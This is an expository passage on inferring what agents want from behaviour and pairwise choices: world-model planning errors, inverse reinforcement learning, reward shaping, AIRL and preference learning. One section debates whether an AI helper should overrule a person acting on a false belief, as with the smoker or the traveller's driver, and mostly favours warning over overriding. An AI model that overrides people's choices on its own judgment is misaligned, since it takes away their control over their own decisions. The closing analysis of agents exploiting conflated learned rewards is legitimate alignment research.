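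Zhu and colleagues prove that watching an agent may never reveal the split. In their example, adapted to the town, a tunnel always leads to the goal, but the traveller only ever considers the bridge and the ferry. She believes that neither works and takes the bridge by default, and the bridge always fails.

If the ferry always works, she would have taken it had she used the true model, so her failure is entirely due to the error in her model. If the ferry never works, the true model would not have helped, and she failed because she never considered the tunnel. Even an observer who knows her model and her planning method can't tell these cases apart until someone tries the ferry, because she makes the same failed crossings in both and her model is right about every trip she makes.

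Jia and colleagues used a different test, which requires a known solution to the task. They checked whether this solution scored better under the model than every candidate the search had tried. If it did, the search had caused the failure, because the solution would have been chosen if the search had included it. The search caused 17 of 20 failures in a task of pushing a T-shaped block, but none in Metaworld. Making the search four times as large improved real outcomes only where the search had caused the failures.

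One can also keep the model and change the planner. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three published models. The original planner varied every movement independently, although movements in the training data tended to continue for several steps. A planner that held each movement for several steps cut failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts. This suggests that at least 55% of the original failures were avoidable with the same models, though allowing for chance lowers that minimum to 38%.

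The models may still have been inaccurate in those cases. When a planner picks something the model overrates, Yin and colleagues count it as a planning error if another planner could have avoided it, while Jia and colleagues would usually attribute it to the model.

Zhu and colleagues propose acting on a model's prediction only when the predicted advantage is larger than the model's possible error. In Model 1, the bridge has an advantage of 0.243 over the ferry, so the traveller should check the bridge first if her estimate of that advantage could be off by more than 0.243. Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of trials needed for this check.

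In tests of the rule, a separate world model suggested changes to the actions of language models that use software tools. One of the language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, succeeded in 63% of tasks when it ignored the suggestions, 51% when it always accepted them and 92% when it followed the rule.

### When someone else has the better model

*Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies an employer who knows the true dynamics and a worker who plans with a wrong model. The employer can't dictate the worker's actions but can promise payments that depend on what happens.

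Suppose an employer wants the traveller to carry a parcel over the bridge, and she will do it for an expected payment of 0.1. Both correctly believe that she has a 0.8 chance of getting across, whatever the weather. The employer can promise her 0.125 on arrival, which costs 0.1 on average. But if she thinks there is a 10% chance of snow and the employer knows that it is 1%, the employer can instead promise 1.25 for arriving in snow. She values this promise at 0.8 × 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.1, but it costs the employer only 0.01 on average.

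Yılmaz and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Workers with a wrong model received larger promises but smaller payments than workers who shared the employer's model, and the employer did better. An employer that did not know the worker's model could often infer it from the worker's choices, though less reliably when the two interacted for only one step at a time.

### Serving a preference that rests on a false belief

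A helper could use the same knowledge for the person's benefit. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke or do what he would want if his beliefs were accurate. Developers face a similar question when they train an AI on comparisons that people made under false beliefs.

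Both options use the smoker's reward function, but with different transition models. Suppose the traveller asks a driver who knows Model 2 to take her to the bridge. The driver can take her there, which gets her 0.162, or to the ferry, which gets her 0.405. The driver should first tell her about the damage. The choice is difficult only if there is no time to explain or she doesn't believe the driver.

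The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that morality should be based on people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. The preferences they show in their behaviour may rest on mistakes. On this view, the smoker truly prefers not to smoke.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton asks what a fully informed version of a person would want his actual self to want. In one example, a man called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The informed self gives advice, and what it advises can differ from what it would want for itself. If the traveller in the town already knew the state of the bridge, she would have no use for an engineer's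 report, but she would want her uninformed self to read it.

Critics object that such accounts invite paternalism, since a helper could overrule people and claim to be serving their true preferences. John Stuart Mill discussed a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the bystander should warn him and let him decide. The traveller's bridge still works one time in five, so Mill would probably have the driver warn her and then go where she asks.

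One reason to agree with Mill is that the driver may be wrong. If Model 1 is true, taking her to the ferry leaves her 0.243 worse off, the same amount by which she benefits if Model 2 is true. So overruling her helps on average only if the driver is more likely to be right than she is when they disagree. Suppose the driver is right about bridges 95% of the time and she is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the driver is right only 68% of the time. If she also dislikes being overruled, with a reward of −0.1, the driver would need to be at least 71% sure to overrule her, and so should take her to the bridge. Many critics would add that she has a right to make her own mistakes, regardless of this calculation.

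Correcting only some of an agent's false beliefs can also make its plan worse. Suppose Model 2 is true, but the traveller gives the bridge 0.8 and the ferry 0.9. Both figures are too high, but she takes the ferry, which is the better choice. If the driver corrects only her belief about the ferry, to 0.5, she will switch to the bridge.

Other critics doubt that a fully informed self is well defined. Correcting only a person's transition model avoids this problem, because her rewards and the true probabilities determine a single set of state values. But learning what something is like can also change what she wants for its own sake, and the result may depend on the order in which she learns things. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that one person can't know at first hand what every possible life would be like. For example, to know what it is like to live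 in a closed community with no idea of the alternatives, she would have to be ignorant of them herself.

This last objection has little force against a helper that corrects beliefs about consequences and leaves rewards alone. Such a helper suits the smoker, who by description would not smoke if he knew the risk. Someone else might know the risk and enjoy smoking enough to accept it, and the helper could find it hard to tell the two apart by watching them. Telling both the facts is fairly safe, since it would change the first man's mind and leave the second free to carry on. Hiding their cigarettes would need a much stronger justification, even for the man with the false belief, because he may also care about making the decision himself.

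## Whether behaviour can reveal rewards and beliefs separately

Suppose Model 2 is true, so the bridge leads to the goal with probability 0.2, and two travellers set off for the bridge. The first wrongly believes Model 1 and cares only about the goal. The second knows the true odds but enjoys bridges, so being at one has a reward of 0.5 for her. She values the bridge at 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68 and the ferry at 0.45. An observer watching them leave town sees the same behaviour from both.

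Telling both travellers the true odds separates them, provided they believe what they are told. The first switches to the ferry and the second still takes the bridge. But this would not separate the second traveller from a third who enjoys bridges just as much and starts out believing Model 1. The third values the bridge at 1.22 before she hears the odds and at 0.68 afterwards, so she takes it either way.

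### More unknowns than observations

In economics, the *identification problem* is to determine whether only one combination of r, P and γ could have produced a given policy. Rawat and Rust explain that, without further assumptions, many combinations could have, because a policy has fewer free numbers than r, P and γ together. With five states and two actions in each, a policy has five free numbers, one probability per state. The reward function has 10, the transition model has 40, and the discount factor is one more.

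An agent that always takes the best action reveals even less, because the observer learns only which action is best. Most methods therefore assume that the agent usually takes better actions but sometimes takes worse ones:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(Q(s,a)/\lambda\right)$$

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and λ sets how noisy the choices are. Economists usually attribute the noise to temporary influences on taste that the observer can't see, while machine learning researchers usually assume that the agent randomises. At λ = 0.1, a traveller who believes Model 1 goes to the bridge on 92% of her trips. An observer who knows λ can use this frequency to calculate that the two trips differ in value by 0.243, but can't calculate the value of either trip.

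Even if the observer knows P and γ, five numbers can't determine ten rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (the usual name for inferring rewards from behaviour), show that the five missing numbers are the state values. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any list of state values, exactly one reward function produces both.

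### Potential-based shaping

One can see how this happens by changing a reward function without changing the behaviour it leads to. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each state, and let

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

This is *potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Engineers use it to help artificial agents learn faster. At each step the agent loses h for the state it is in and gains the discounted h of the state it reaches. Over a whole path, each gain cancels the loss at the next step:

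$$-h(s_0) + \gamma h(s_1) - \gamma h(s_1) + \gamma^2 h(s_2) - \dots = -h(s_0)$$

In the town, h counts as zero once the episode is over. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy from s₀ by the same amount. The best policy stays the same, but each state's value changes from V(s) to V(s) − h(s).

Since h can be anything, agents that act alike can rank states in any order. Here are the state values of three agents who all believe Model 1 and all take the bridge:

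| State | Original traveller | Shaped with h = V | Shaped with h = 2V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bridge | 0.72 | 0 | −0.72 |
| Town | 0.648 | 0 | −0.648 |
| Ferry | 0.45 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Dead end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third agent's preferences are the reverse of the traveller's. Her rewards are −1 at the goal, −0.486 for setting off to the ferry, and 0 for everything else. She wants to avoid the goal, and the ferry would give her a better chance of that, but it isn't worth the penalty. An observer could never learn this by watching her leave town. If the observer offered to take each agent directly to any state, the traveller would choose the goal, the third agent would choose the dead end, and the second would not care.

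The second agent's rewards are the traveller's *advantages*, or how far each action falls short of the best one. They are 0 for going to the bridge and −0.243 for going to the ferry. If the bridge is damaged and everyone knows it, the traveller switches to the ferry, but the second agent still goes to the bridge because her rewards don't depend on getting across. An observer who mistook the advantages for the traveller's rewards would predict the traveller perfectly until the damage, then wrongly expect her to keep going to the bridge.

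The old belief enters these rewards because they are averaged over next states. If the shaping instead depended on the state the agent actually reached, crossing the bridge would earn 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18 when it led to the goal and −0.72 when it led to the dead end. These average to 0 when the chance of success is 0.8 and to −0.54 when it is 0.2, so an agent with these rewards would switch to the ferry. Recording only the average of 0 as the reward for crossing builds the 0.8 into the reward function.

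In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide to what people will do under a new government policy, because people will plan differently. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the world's highest and have varied little. Past behaviour could not directly show how drivers would respond to a lower tax. The researchers instead estimated what drivers want and used this to simulate the effects of other taxes. Similarly, a self-driving car that learned its rewards from city driving might drive badly in the country if those rewards contained assumptions about city traffic.

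Some predictions don't require knowing the true rewards. All three agents in the table prefer setting off for the bridge by 0.243, so a toll that reduces reward by more than this would make any of them choose the ferry.

### Assuming the beliefs or the rewards

Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The researcher can then estimate P from what happens. Methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without a transition model, make the same assumption implicitly.

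For the first traveller, this assumption is false. She takes the bridge on 92% of her trips because she thinks it works 80% of the time. An observer who assumes she knows the true figure of 20% will conclude that she gets a reward of 0.54 from being at the bridge, and will predict that news of the damage would not change how often she takes it.

Knowing the beliefs is also not enough to determine the rewards, as the table shows. Researchers often add an *anchor*, an action in each state whose reward they claim to know. In the example with five states and two actions, this cuts the unknown rewards from ten to five, which a policy can determine. In a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, Lee, Sudhir and Wang set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong anchor can fit behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong.

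One can instead assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues did this. They assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and inferred what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. They argue that distorted beliefs explain why the servers' choices were not optimal.

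The study also restricted the form that beliefs could take. The town example shows why knowing the reward may not be enough. If the observer knows that the first traveller cares only about reaching the goal, he can infer from her 92% that she thinks the bridge's probability of getting her there is 0.3 higher than the ferry's. He can't tell whether she gives them 0.8 and 0.5, or 0.6 and 0.3. The second traveller also loves bridges, so the assumed reward is wrong for her. She would take the bridge on 89% of her trips, and an observer who ignored her love of bridges would conclude that she thinks it works about 76% of the time. Assuming the reward seems safer in professional tennis, where winning matters a great deal, though a server might also be saving energy for later games.

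### Watching the same agent in two environments

Let b be how much more a traveller enjoys being at the bridge than at the ferry, and g how much more she wants the goal than the dead end. If she believes that the bridge works with probability p and the ferry with probability 0.5, going to the bridge is better by

$$0.9\,b + 0.81\,(p - 0.5)\,g$$

At p = 0.8 this is 0.9b + 0.243g, and at p = 0.2 it is 0.9b − 0.243g. The observer needs both measurements to determine b and g. For someone who cares only about the goal, the observer measures 0.243 before the damage and −0.243 after it, so b = 0 and g = 1. For someone who also enjoys bridges, the measurements are 0.693 and 0.207, so b = 0.5 and g = 1.

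Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Behaviour in each environment does not determine the state values, but the rewards must be the same in both. With S states and A actions, this gives S × A linear equations for the 2S unknown state values. If the actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments, the solution is unique up to a constant that does not affect behaviour. Two different discount factors can also be enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping: the method fails if shaping the true reward one way in the first environment and a different way in the second can produce the same reward.

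The town is too simple for the full theorem to apply. It gives six equations, one for each action available in each state, but has ten unknowns. The observer can't tell, for example, whether a traveller enjoys being at the bridge or enjoys the walk there.

The observer also has to know what the agent believes in each environment. A traveller who has not heard about the damage prefers the bridge by 0.243 in both environments. If the observer assumes she knows about the damage, the equations give b = 0.27 and g = 0, so she seems to like bridges and not care whether she gets across.

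Small differences between environments also don't help much. If the bridge's chance of success changed only from 0.80 to 0.78, an error of 0.01 in the measured change would shift the estimate of g by 0.62. If it changed from 0.80 to 0.20, the same error would shift the estimate by only 0.02.

The number of environments an observer needs depends on how freely it can choose them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies an observer who can put the agent in any environment. The number needed to find the rewards of d states to within ε grows only with the logarithm of d/ε. In practice, the observer may have to wait for the environment to change. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that observing one person in a changing environment can work as well as observing several people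 in different ones, as long as the rewards stay the same.

That paper also proves that identification can fail when the state includes variables the agent can't influence. For instance, if a traveller loves sunshine but can't affect the weather, her choice of crossing won't reveal that preference.

### Removing the shaping with one environment

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to recover a reward free of shaping from a single environment. Their method, AIRL, trains a policy to imitate an expert and a second model, the discriminator, to tell the imitation from the real thing. The discriminator scores each step from s to s′ with

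$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Both g and h are learned functions. h is meant to absorb the shaping, leaving g as the reward. This requires g to depend only on the state, because if it could also depend on the action, it could equal the advantages instead.

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the state value plus a constant, if three conditions hold. The true reward must depend only on the state. Each action in a given state must always lead to the same next state. Finally, a chain of links must connect every state to every other, where two states are linked if both can follow directly from some third state.

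The researchers tested the method by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new agent in another. In small random environments with 16 states, the version of g that ignored actions recovered the true reward, and the new agent acted optimally after the transitions changed. The version that included actions learned the advantages, and its agent did only slightly better than random. In a maze, they moved the wall to block the old route, and only the version that ignored actions consistently led the new agent to the goal.

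The hardest test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. The researchers shrank and disabled two of its legs. With the reward from AIRL, a new agent learned to turn and crawl forward on the other two, for an average score of 130.3. Copying the original policy gave a score of −58.8, and training on the true reward gave 315.5. AIRL recovered enough of the reward to produce sensible behaviour in a changed body, but much of the performance was lost.

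A reward that depends only on the state can still be wrong. Suppose an agent gives the ferry a reward of −0.27 and every other state, including the goal, a reward of 0. Under Model 1 it prefers the bridge by 0.243, as the traveller does, but under Model 2 it still takes the bridge. Fu and colleagues' proof does not apply to the town, because the crossings have uncertain outcomes and the states are not all linked.

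Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with uncertain outcomes in which all the states are linked but the method can still fail. It has two states that the agent can never leave, much like the goal and the dead end. They propose a different condition that in effect allows only one such trap, which can be a single state or a group of states. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that large environments with random transitions almost always meet this condition, and attribute poor results to the learning algorithms used with AIRL.

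This condition can't be sufficient, however, because an environment where every action has the same effects could meet it, and the agent's choices there would reveal nothing about its rewards. Many real tasks also have more than one permanent ending, such as winning and losing a game.

AIRL also assumes that the expert's beliefs match the environment. It can help separate rewards from state values, but the first traveller's false belief would still appear in the inferred reward as a preference for bridges.

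### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) allow for false beliefs by treating a person's mistakes as good plans based on a wrong model. They first watch the person do tasks with known rewards and infer the transition model that would make those actions sensible. They then use this model to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

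An observer could ask each of the two travellers to advise a stranger who only wants to get across. The first would recommend the bridge and the second the ferry. From their answers, the observer could learn what each believes and work out that only the second takes the bridge because she likes it.

A single task with a known reward may not be enough to identify a person's beliefs, because anything she does on her way to a target could be explained by a belief that every action leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets, and sometimes also assume that the person's beliefs are close to the truth. In simulations where they knew the true beliefs and rewards, this recovered both well. A method that inferred beliefs and rewards at the same time, without tasks whose rewards were known, did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

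They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft between two flags. The players tended to crash, as if they underestimated gravity. The method inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then had a program use the inferred model to work out where each player was trying to go, and choose the action that would actually take the craft there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average rating of whether the game carried out their intended actions, on a scale of 1 to 7, was 2.75 without help and 5.25 with it.

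This shows that the inferred model was useful, but not that the players believed it. Someone who knew exactly how fast the game ran but reacted slowly might play much the same way. The researchers mention that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because it takes less effort.

### When the agent may not be rational

All these methods assume that the agent chooses reasonably well given its beliefs. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), ask what happens without this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, including any biases and false beliefs. The observer sees only the policy. These descriptions all fit the original traveller:

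- She wants to reach the goal and plans well.
- She wants to avoid the goal and always picks the worst plan for avoiding it.
- She wants nothing and takes the bridge anyway.
- She looks only one step ahead, and wants to do exactly what she does.

Any reward function fits any policy with a suitable planner. Observing the agent in new environments may not help. If the bridge is damaged, a traveller who wants to reach the goal and plans well will switch to the ferry, and so will one who wants to avoid the goal and plans as badly as possible. A helper that knows only the policy therefore can't rule out doing great harm, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the policy makes its loss at least half of the worst possible.

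Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this would not work here. They measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces a planner and a reward function can also produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more instructions turn the policy into either of the last two descriptions in the list, so neither can be much more complex than the simplest description that fits. The second is not much more complex either, because a program that looks for the worst plan is about as short as one that looks for the best.

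They also conjecture that a description of a real person that most of us would accept is much more complex than these degenerate ones. It would have to specify how strongly each bias affects her and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so a description would reflect its writer's judgement. The conjecture is plausible but unproven, and it seems less likely to hold for simple agents. For example, the shortest description of the traveller's behaviour across many environments may well be that she wants to cross and plans well. The argument that simplicity can't rule out the alternatives doesn't depend on the conjecture.

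However, the result is about what one can learn from a policy alone. Evidence about how an agent reaches its decisions could help. For instance, a traveller who takes the bridge without considering the alternatives is probably acting from habit. Asking people what they want also helps, although one has to assume that they usually know and tell the truth.

People manage to work out what others want, and often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that a machine would need similar assumptions. An obvious candidate is that people usually try to get what they want, which rules out the traveller who plans as badly as possible.

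Assumptions that separate false beliefs from poor planning are harder to find. Zhu and colleagues showed that watching an agent may never reveal which of the two caused its failures. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust found relatively little work on the question. They also report a 2025 result by Kang and colleagues that methods which only match an expert's behaviour do not determine the values of actions in situations the expert never enters. A helper might need those values most in these situations.

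Inferred rewards can still predict behaviour well when the assumptions are roughly right. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, who used data from families in the control group of a field experiment on school subsidies in Mexico. Their model accurately predicted how families that received the subsidy would respond. Responses to a subsidy are relatively easy to predict because it changes what people get in a known way and is easy to understand. Responses are harder to predict when people may not have noticed a change or may not believe it.

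## What pairwise choices measure: ends, means or both

An observer who can't learn enough from what people do can ask them to choose between two options, and repeat this for many pairs. AI developers train their systems on such choices, and researchers use them to study what language models prefer.

The usual way to analyse the answers is to give each option x a score u(x) such that

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \sigma\big(u(x) - u(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

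Two options with equal scores are each chosen half the time. An option that scores 1 point higher than the other is chosen 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher is chosen 95% of the time. A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them.

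Suppose an observer offers to put the traveller at either the bridge or the ferry. She believes Model 1 and her choices are as noisy as before (λ = 0.1), so she picks the bridge 94% of the time. An observer who knows λ can work out that the bridge scores 0.27 higher than the ferry (0.72 − 0.45). Once she hears about the damage, she picks the bridge only 6% of the time, and the difference becomes −0.27. The reward at both places is 0 throughout. The scores fitted to her choices are her state values, as they will be for anyone who considers what comes next before choosing.

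Choices like these would distinguish the three agents with shaped rewards, who all took the bridge. But to work out r from V, an observer still has to know what the chooser believes.

### Three ways to score a clip

Developers often show people two short clips of an agent at work and ask which is better. To learn a reward function from the answers, they have to assume something about how people judge a clip. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three possible scores for a clip that runs from state s₀ to state s_T:

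| Score | Formula | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) | Rewards during the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)] | How far each action falls short of the best one |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T) | Rewards during the clip, plus the value of where it ends |

Their example is a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. For a numerical version, suppose the grid is a row of eight cells with the treasure in cell 8. Each step gives a reward of -1, and reaching the treasure gives a reward of 10. The robot starts in cell 2. In clip A it takes one step left, to cell 1. In clip B it takes two steps right, to cell 4.

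Someone who knows that the row has a wall at each end should prefer B. But someone who believes the row wraps around, so that a robot moving left from cell 1 appears in cell 8, should prefer A, because it would then end one step from the treasure.

| Score | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, either belief | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage, believing in walls | −2 | 0 |
| Cumulative advantage, believing it wraps | 0 | −4 |
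| Bootstrapped return, believing in walls | 2 | 4 |
| Bootstrapped return, believing it wraps | 8 | 4 |

Partial return favours A whatever the person believes, because A is shorter. The other two scores depend on the person's beliefs, and here they predict the same choices.

But these models lead to different conclusions about what the person wants. Suppose the row has walls but she believes it wraps around, and an assistant that knows about the walls learns from her choices. If the assistant assumes that she judges by cumulative advantage and also knows about the walls, it can explain her liking for A only by a large reward somewhere on the left. If it assumes partial return, it will find over many pairs that she likes clips ending on the left, and will also wrongly infer a large reward there. If it assumes bootstrapped return, it can attribute her liking for cell 1 to V without changing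 r.

V and rewards can be told apart because V counts only at the end of a clip, while rewards count at every step. Take two clips that both run from cell 2 to cell 4, one directly and one with a step forward and a step back first. The direct clip scores higher by 2 whether or not she believes the row wraps around, because both clips end in the same place. If cell 1 had a reward of its own, she would also like clips that only passed through it.

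The clips also need to start in different states. If both clips in every pair started in the same state, potential-based shaping would change their scores equally, and the assistant couldn't rule it out.

### How people actually choose

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives good evidence against partial return. It describes two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first clip, because the scrape lowers the reward and the crash hasn't happened. Knox and colleagues found that cumulative advantage (which they call regret, with the sign reversed) predicted people's choices between clips from a simple driving task better than partial return did. Rewards learned using cumulative advantage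 also served people's goals better.

Actions in that task had deterministic outcomes. Cumulative advantage then equals bootstrapped return minus the value of the clip's starting state, so the two scores predict the same choices between clips that start in the same state. When outcomes are random, the scores can rank even these clips differently. Suppose the traveller believes Model 1 and compares a clip of someone taking the bridge and ending up at the dead end with a clip of someone taking the ferry and reaching the goal. Cumulative advantage favours the bridge clip because the bridge was the better choice under Model 1, while bootstrapped return favours the ferry clip because it reached the goal.

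People can probably judge either way, depending on what they think the question is. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people judge clips without changing what they wanted. People's choices came close to matching a particular score when they were shown its calculated values or trained to use it. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings but not others. In a follow-up, people trained on one of the scores did not follow it when given a new task, perhaps because the exercise was too tiring.

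Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that these differences mostly vanish when people compare single replies from a language model, because each comparison covers only one step. The differences should matter more when people compare long stretches of work by an AI agent.

### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that choices based on bootstrapped return can reveal what a person wants even if her beliefs are false. Their Alignment Theorem rests on two axioms:

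- *Reward representation.* Some reward function r captures her preferences between gambles over infinite histories. She prefers the gamble with the higher average reward per step, and if the averages are equal, the one that gets further ahead in total.
- *Alignment.* She has in mind some policy and some transition model for what happens after a clip ends. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the whole future that she imagines following it.

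In the imagined future, the starting point must also stop mattering in the long run. By the theorem, there is then a pair (r, V) whose bootstrapped returns match all her preferences between clips. In any such pair, r also captures her preferences between whole futures.

The second part is surprising because her choices depend on her beliefs, but r does not. In the proof, her beliefs affect the reward only through the average reward she expects per step, which the proof subtracts from every reward. This average is the same from every starting point, so subtracting it shifts all rewards equally and doesn't change her preferences. Her beliefs otherwise affect only V, which the assistant can discard.

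The town example would break the second axiom if she stayed forever at the goal or the dead end, because where she ended up would matter permanently. It would satisfy the axiom if she returned to the town after each trip. Marklund and Van Roy also show that adding an imaginary state can sometimes make a case that breaks the axiom satisfy it. For example, someone who judges clips by partial return acts as if every clip led to a state where nothing more happens.

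The theorem seems to conflict with the finding that behaviour alone can't separate rewards from beliefs. A person who sends a robot to the left may want it there or may expect treasure there. But her choices between clips can show how much she likes each thing that happens in them, because clips show outcomes. The theorem also requires her preferences between all possible pairs of clips, which is far more data than anyone has.

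Marklund and Van Roy tested a practical version in simulation. A robot moved on a five-by-five grid, with a reward of 1 in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. Two simulated people wanted it to reach that corner, but one wrongly believed that it could leave the grid on one side and come back on the other, so she placed a high value on all the corners. Each compared clips in which the robot visited neighbouring cells at random. The learning program recovered the same reward function from both, although their choices differed. It needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1.

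That is 600 choices per cell of a very small grid. Learning was slower when the researchers multiplied the state values V by 2, 4 or 8, because V then outweighed the rewards. It was faster when both clips in each pair ended in the same state, so V cancelled out.

The simulated people also chose in exactly the way that the program assumed. Marklund and Van Roy work out what happens, given unlimited data, if the assumption is wrong. This table shows whether the learned reward matches what the person wants:

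| How the person judges clips | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

It is safest to assume that choices reflect bootstrapped return, but this doesn't help when a person judges the quality of decisions and has false beliefs. If she believes that the row of cells wraps around, she will judge moving left from cell 1 to be a perfect move. A robot that treats her judgment as a reward will keep walking into the wall forever.

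The theorem also assumes that the person has a single fixed transition model. Marklund and Van Roy point out that a real person might be unsure how the environment works and learn about it from the clips. Someone who watches the robot bump into the wall may stop believing that the row wraps around, and her later choices would then reflect a different V.

### When a learner takes means for ends

Marklund and colleagues ask how much harm it does to mistake value for reward. They say that a learned reward r̂ *conflates* the two if, after some change of zero point and unit,

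$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

for some β above 0 and at most 1. They call β the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the learned reward is simply the state value.

One might expect this to be harmless or even helpful, since it pays an agent for getting into promising positions. It isn't harmless if the agent can wait there. Suppose the traveller is allowed to stand at the bridge for as long as she likes, and a robot learns to treat her Model 1 values as rewards. Standing at the bridge earns it 0.72 per step, which is worth 7.2 in total at γ = 0.9. Crossing at once is worth only 1.44, because the episode then ends. So the robot stays at the bridge and never crosses. It does this for any β above one ninth. (Potential-based shaping doesn't have this effect, because it would charge the robot 0.072 for each step it waited.)

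Marklund and colleagues show that even a very small β can be enough. Their example has three states:

- A *common state* with reward 0. If the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- An *instrumental goal* with reward −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- A *terminal goal* with a large reward M. From there the agent returns to the common state.

The best policy keeps moving. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a round trip takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state. Each trip earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning an average of −1 per step.

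The formulas in the longer version of the paper by Marklund and colleagues give these values, with the common state set to 0:

| State | Reward | Value | Learned reward at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 | 2.55 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

An agent with the learned rewards can get 2.55 on every step by staying at the instrumental goal. If it keeps moving, it gets 2.55 + 19.8 once every 17 steps, an average of 1.31 per step. So it stays, and the person gets −1 per step, the worst average possible. The terminal goal still has by far the highest learned reward, but the agent can't be there often.

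For these numbers, any β above 0.13 produces this result. When M is large and ε small, the threshold is roughly ε + 1/M, so with M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000 a β of 0.2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any β, however small, there are values of M and ε for which an agent that maximises the learned reward stays at the instrumental goal.

They also prove that a common method of learning rewards can produce complete conflation. Suppose people compare two clips that each show a single step from the same state s₀, one to s₁ and the other to s₁′. A person who looks ahead scores them as r(s₀) + V(s₁) and r(s₀) + V(s₁′). The first term cancels, so her choices depend only on V(s₁) − V(s₁′). The learning method assumes people add up only the rewards of the states they see, so it treats this difference as a difference in reward. If enough pairs link all the states, the method recovers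 V plus a constant. In the three-state example, the agent then gets stuck whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only about 1.08 at ε = 1/15.

With longer clips, the method would recover a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues proved their result about slight conflation only for this example, and they expect that real learned rewards won't fit their definition exactly. They suggest the danger arises when the agent can't often revisit high-reward states and can easily stay in a state with high value but below-average reward. A task in which agents can't wait around, such as a game with a clock, should be much safer.

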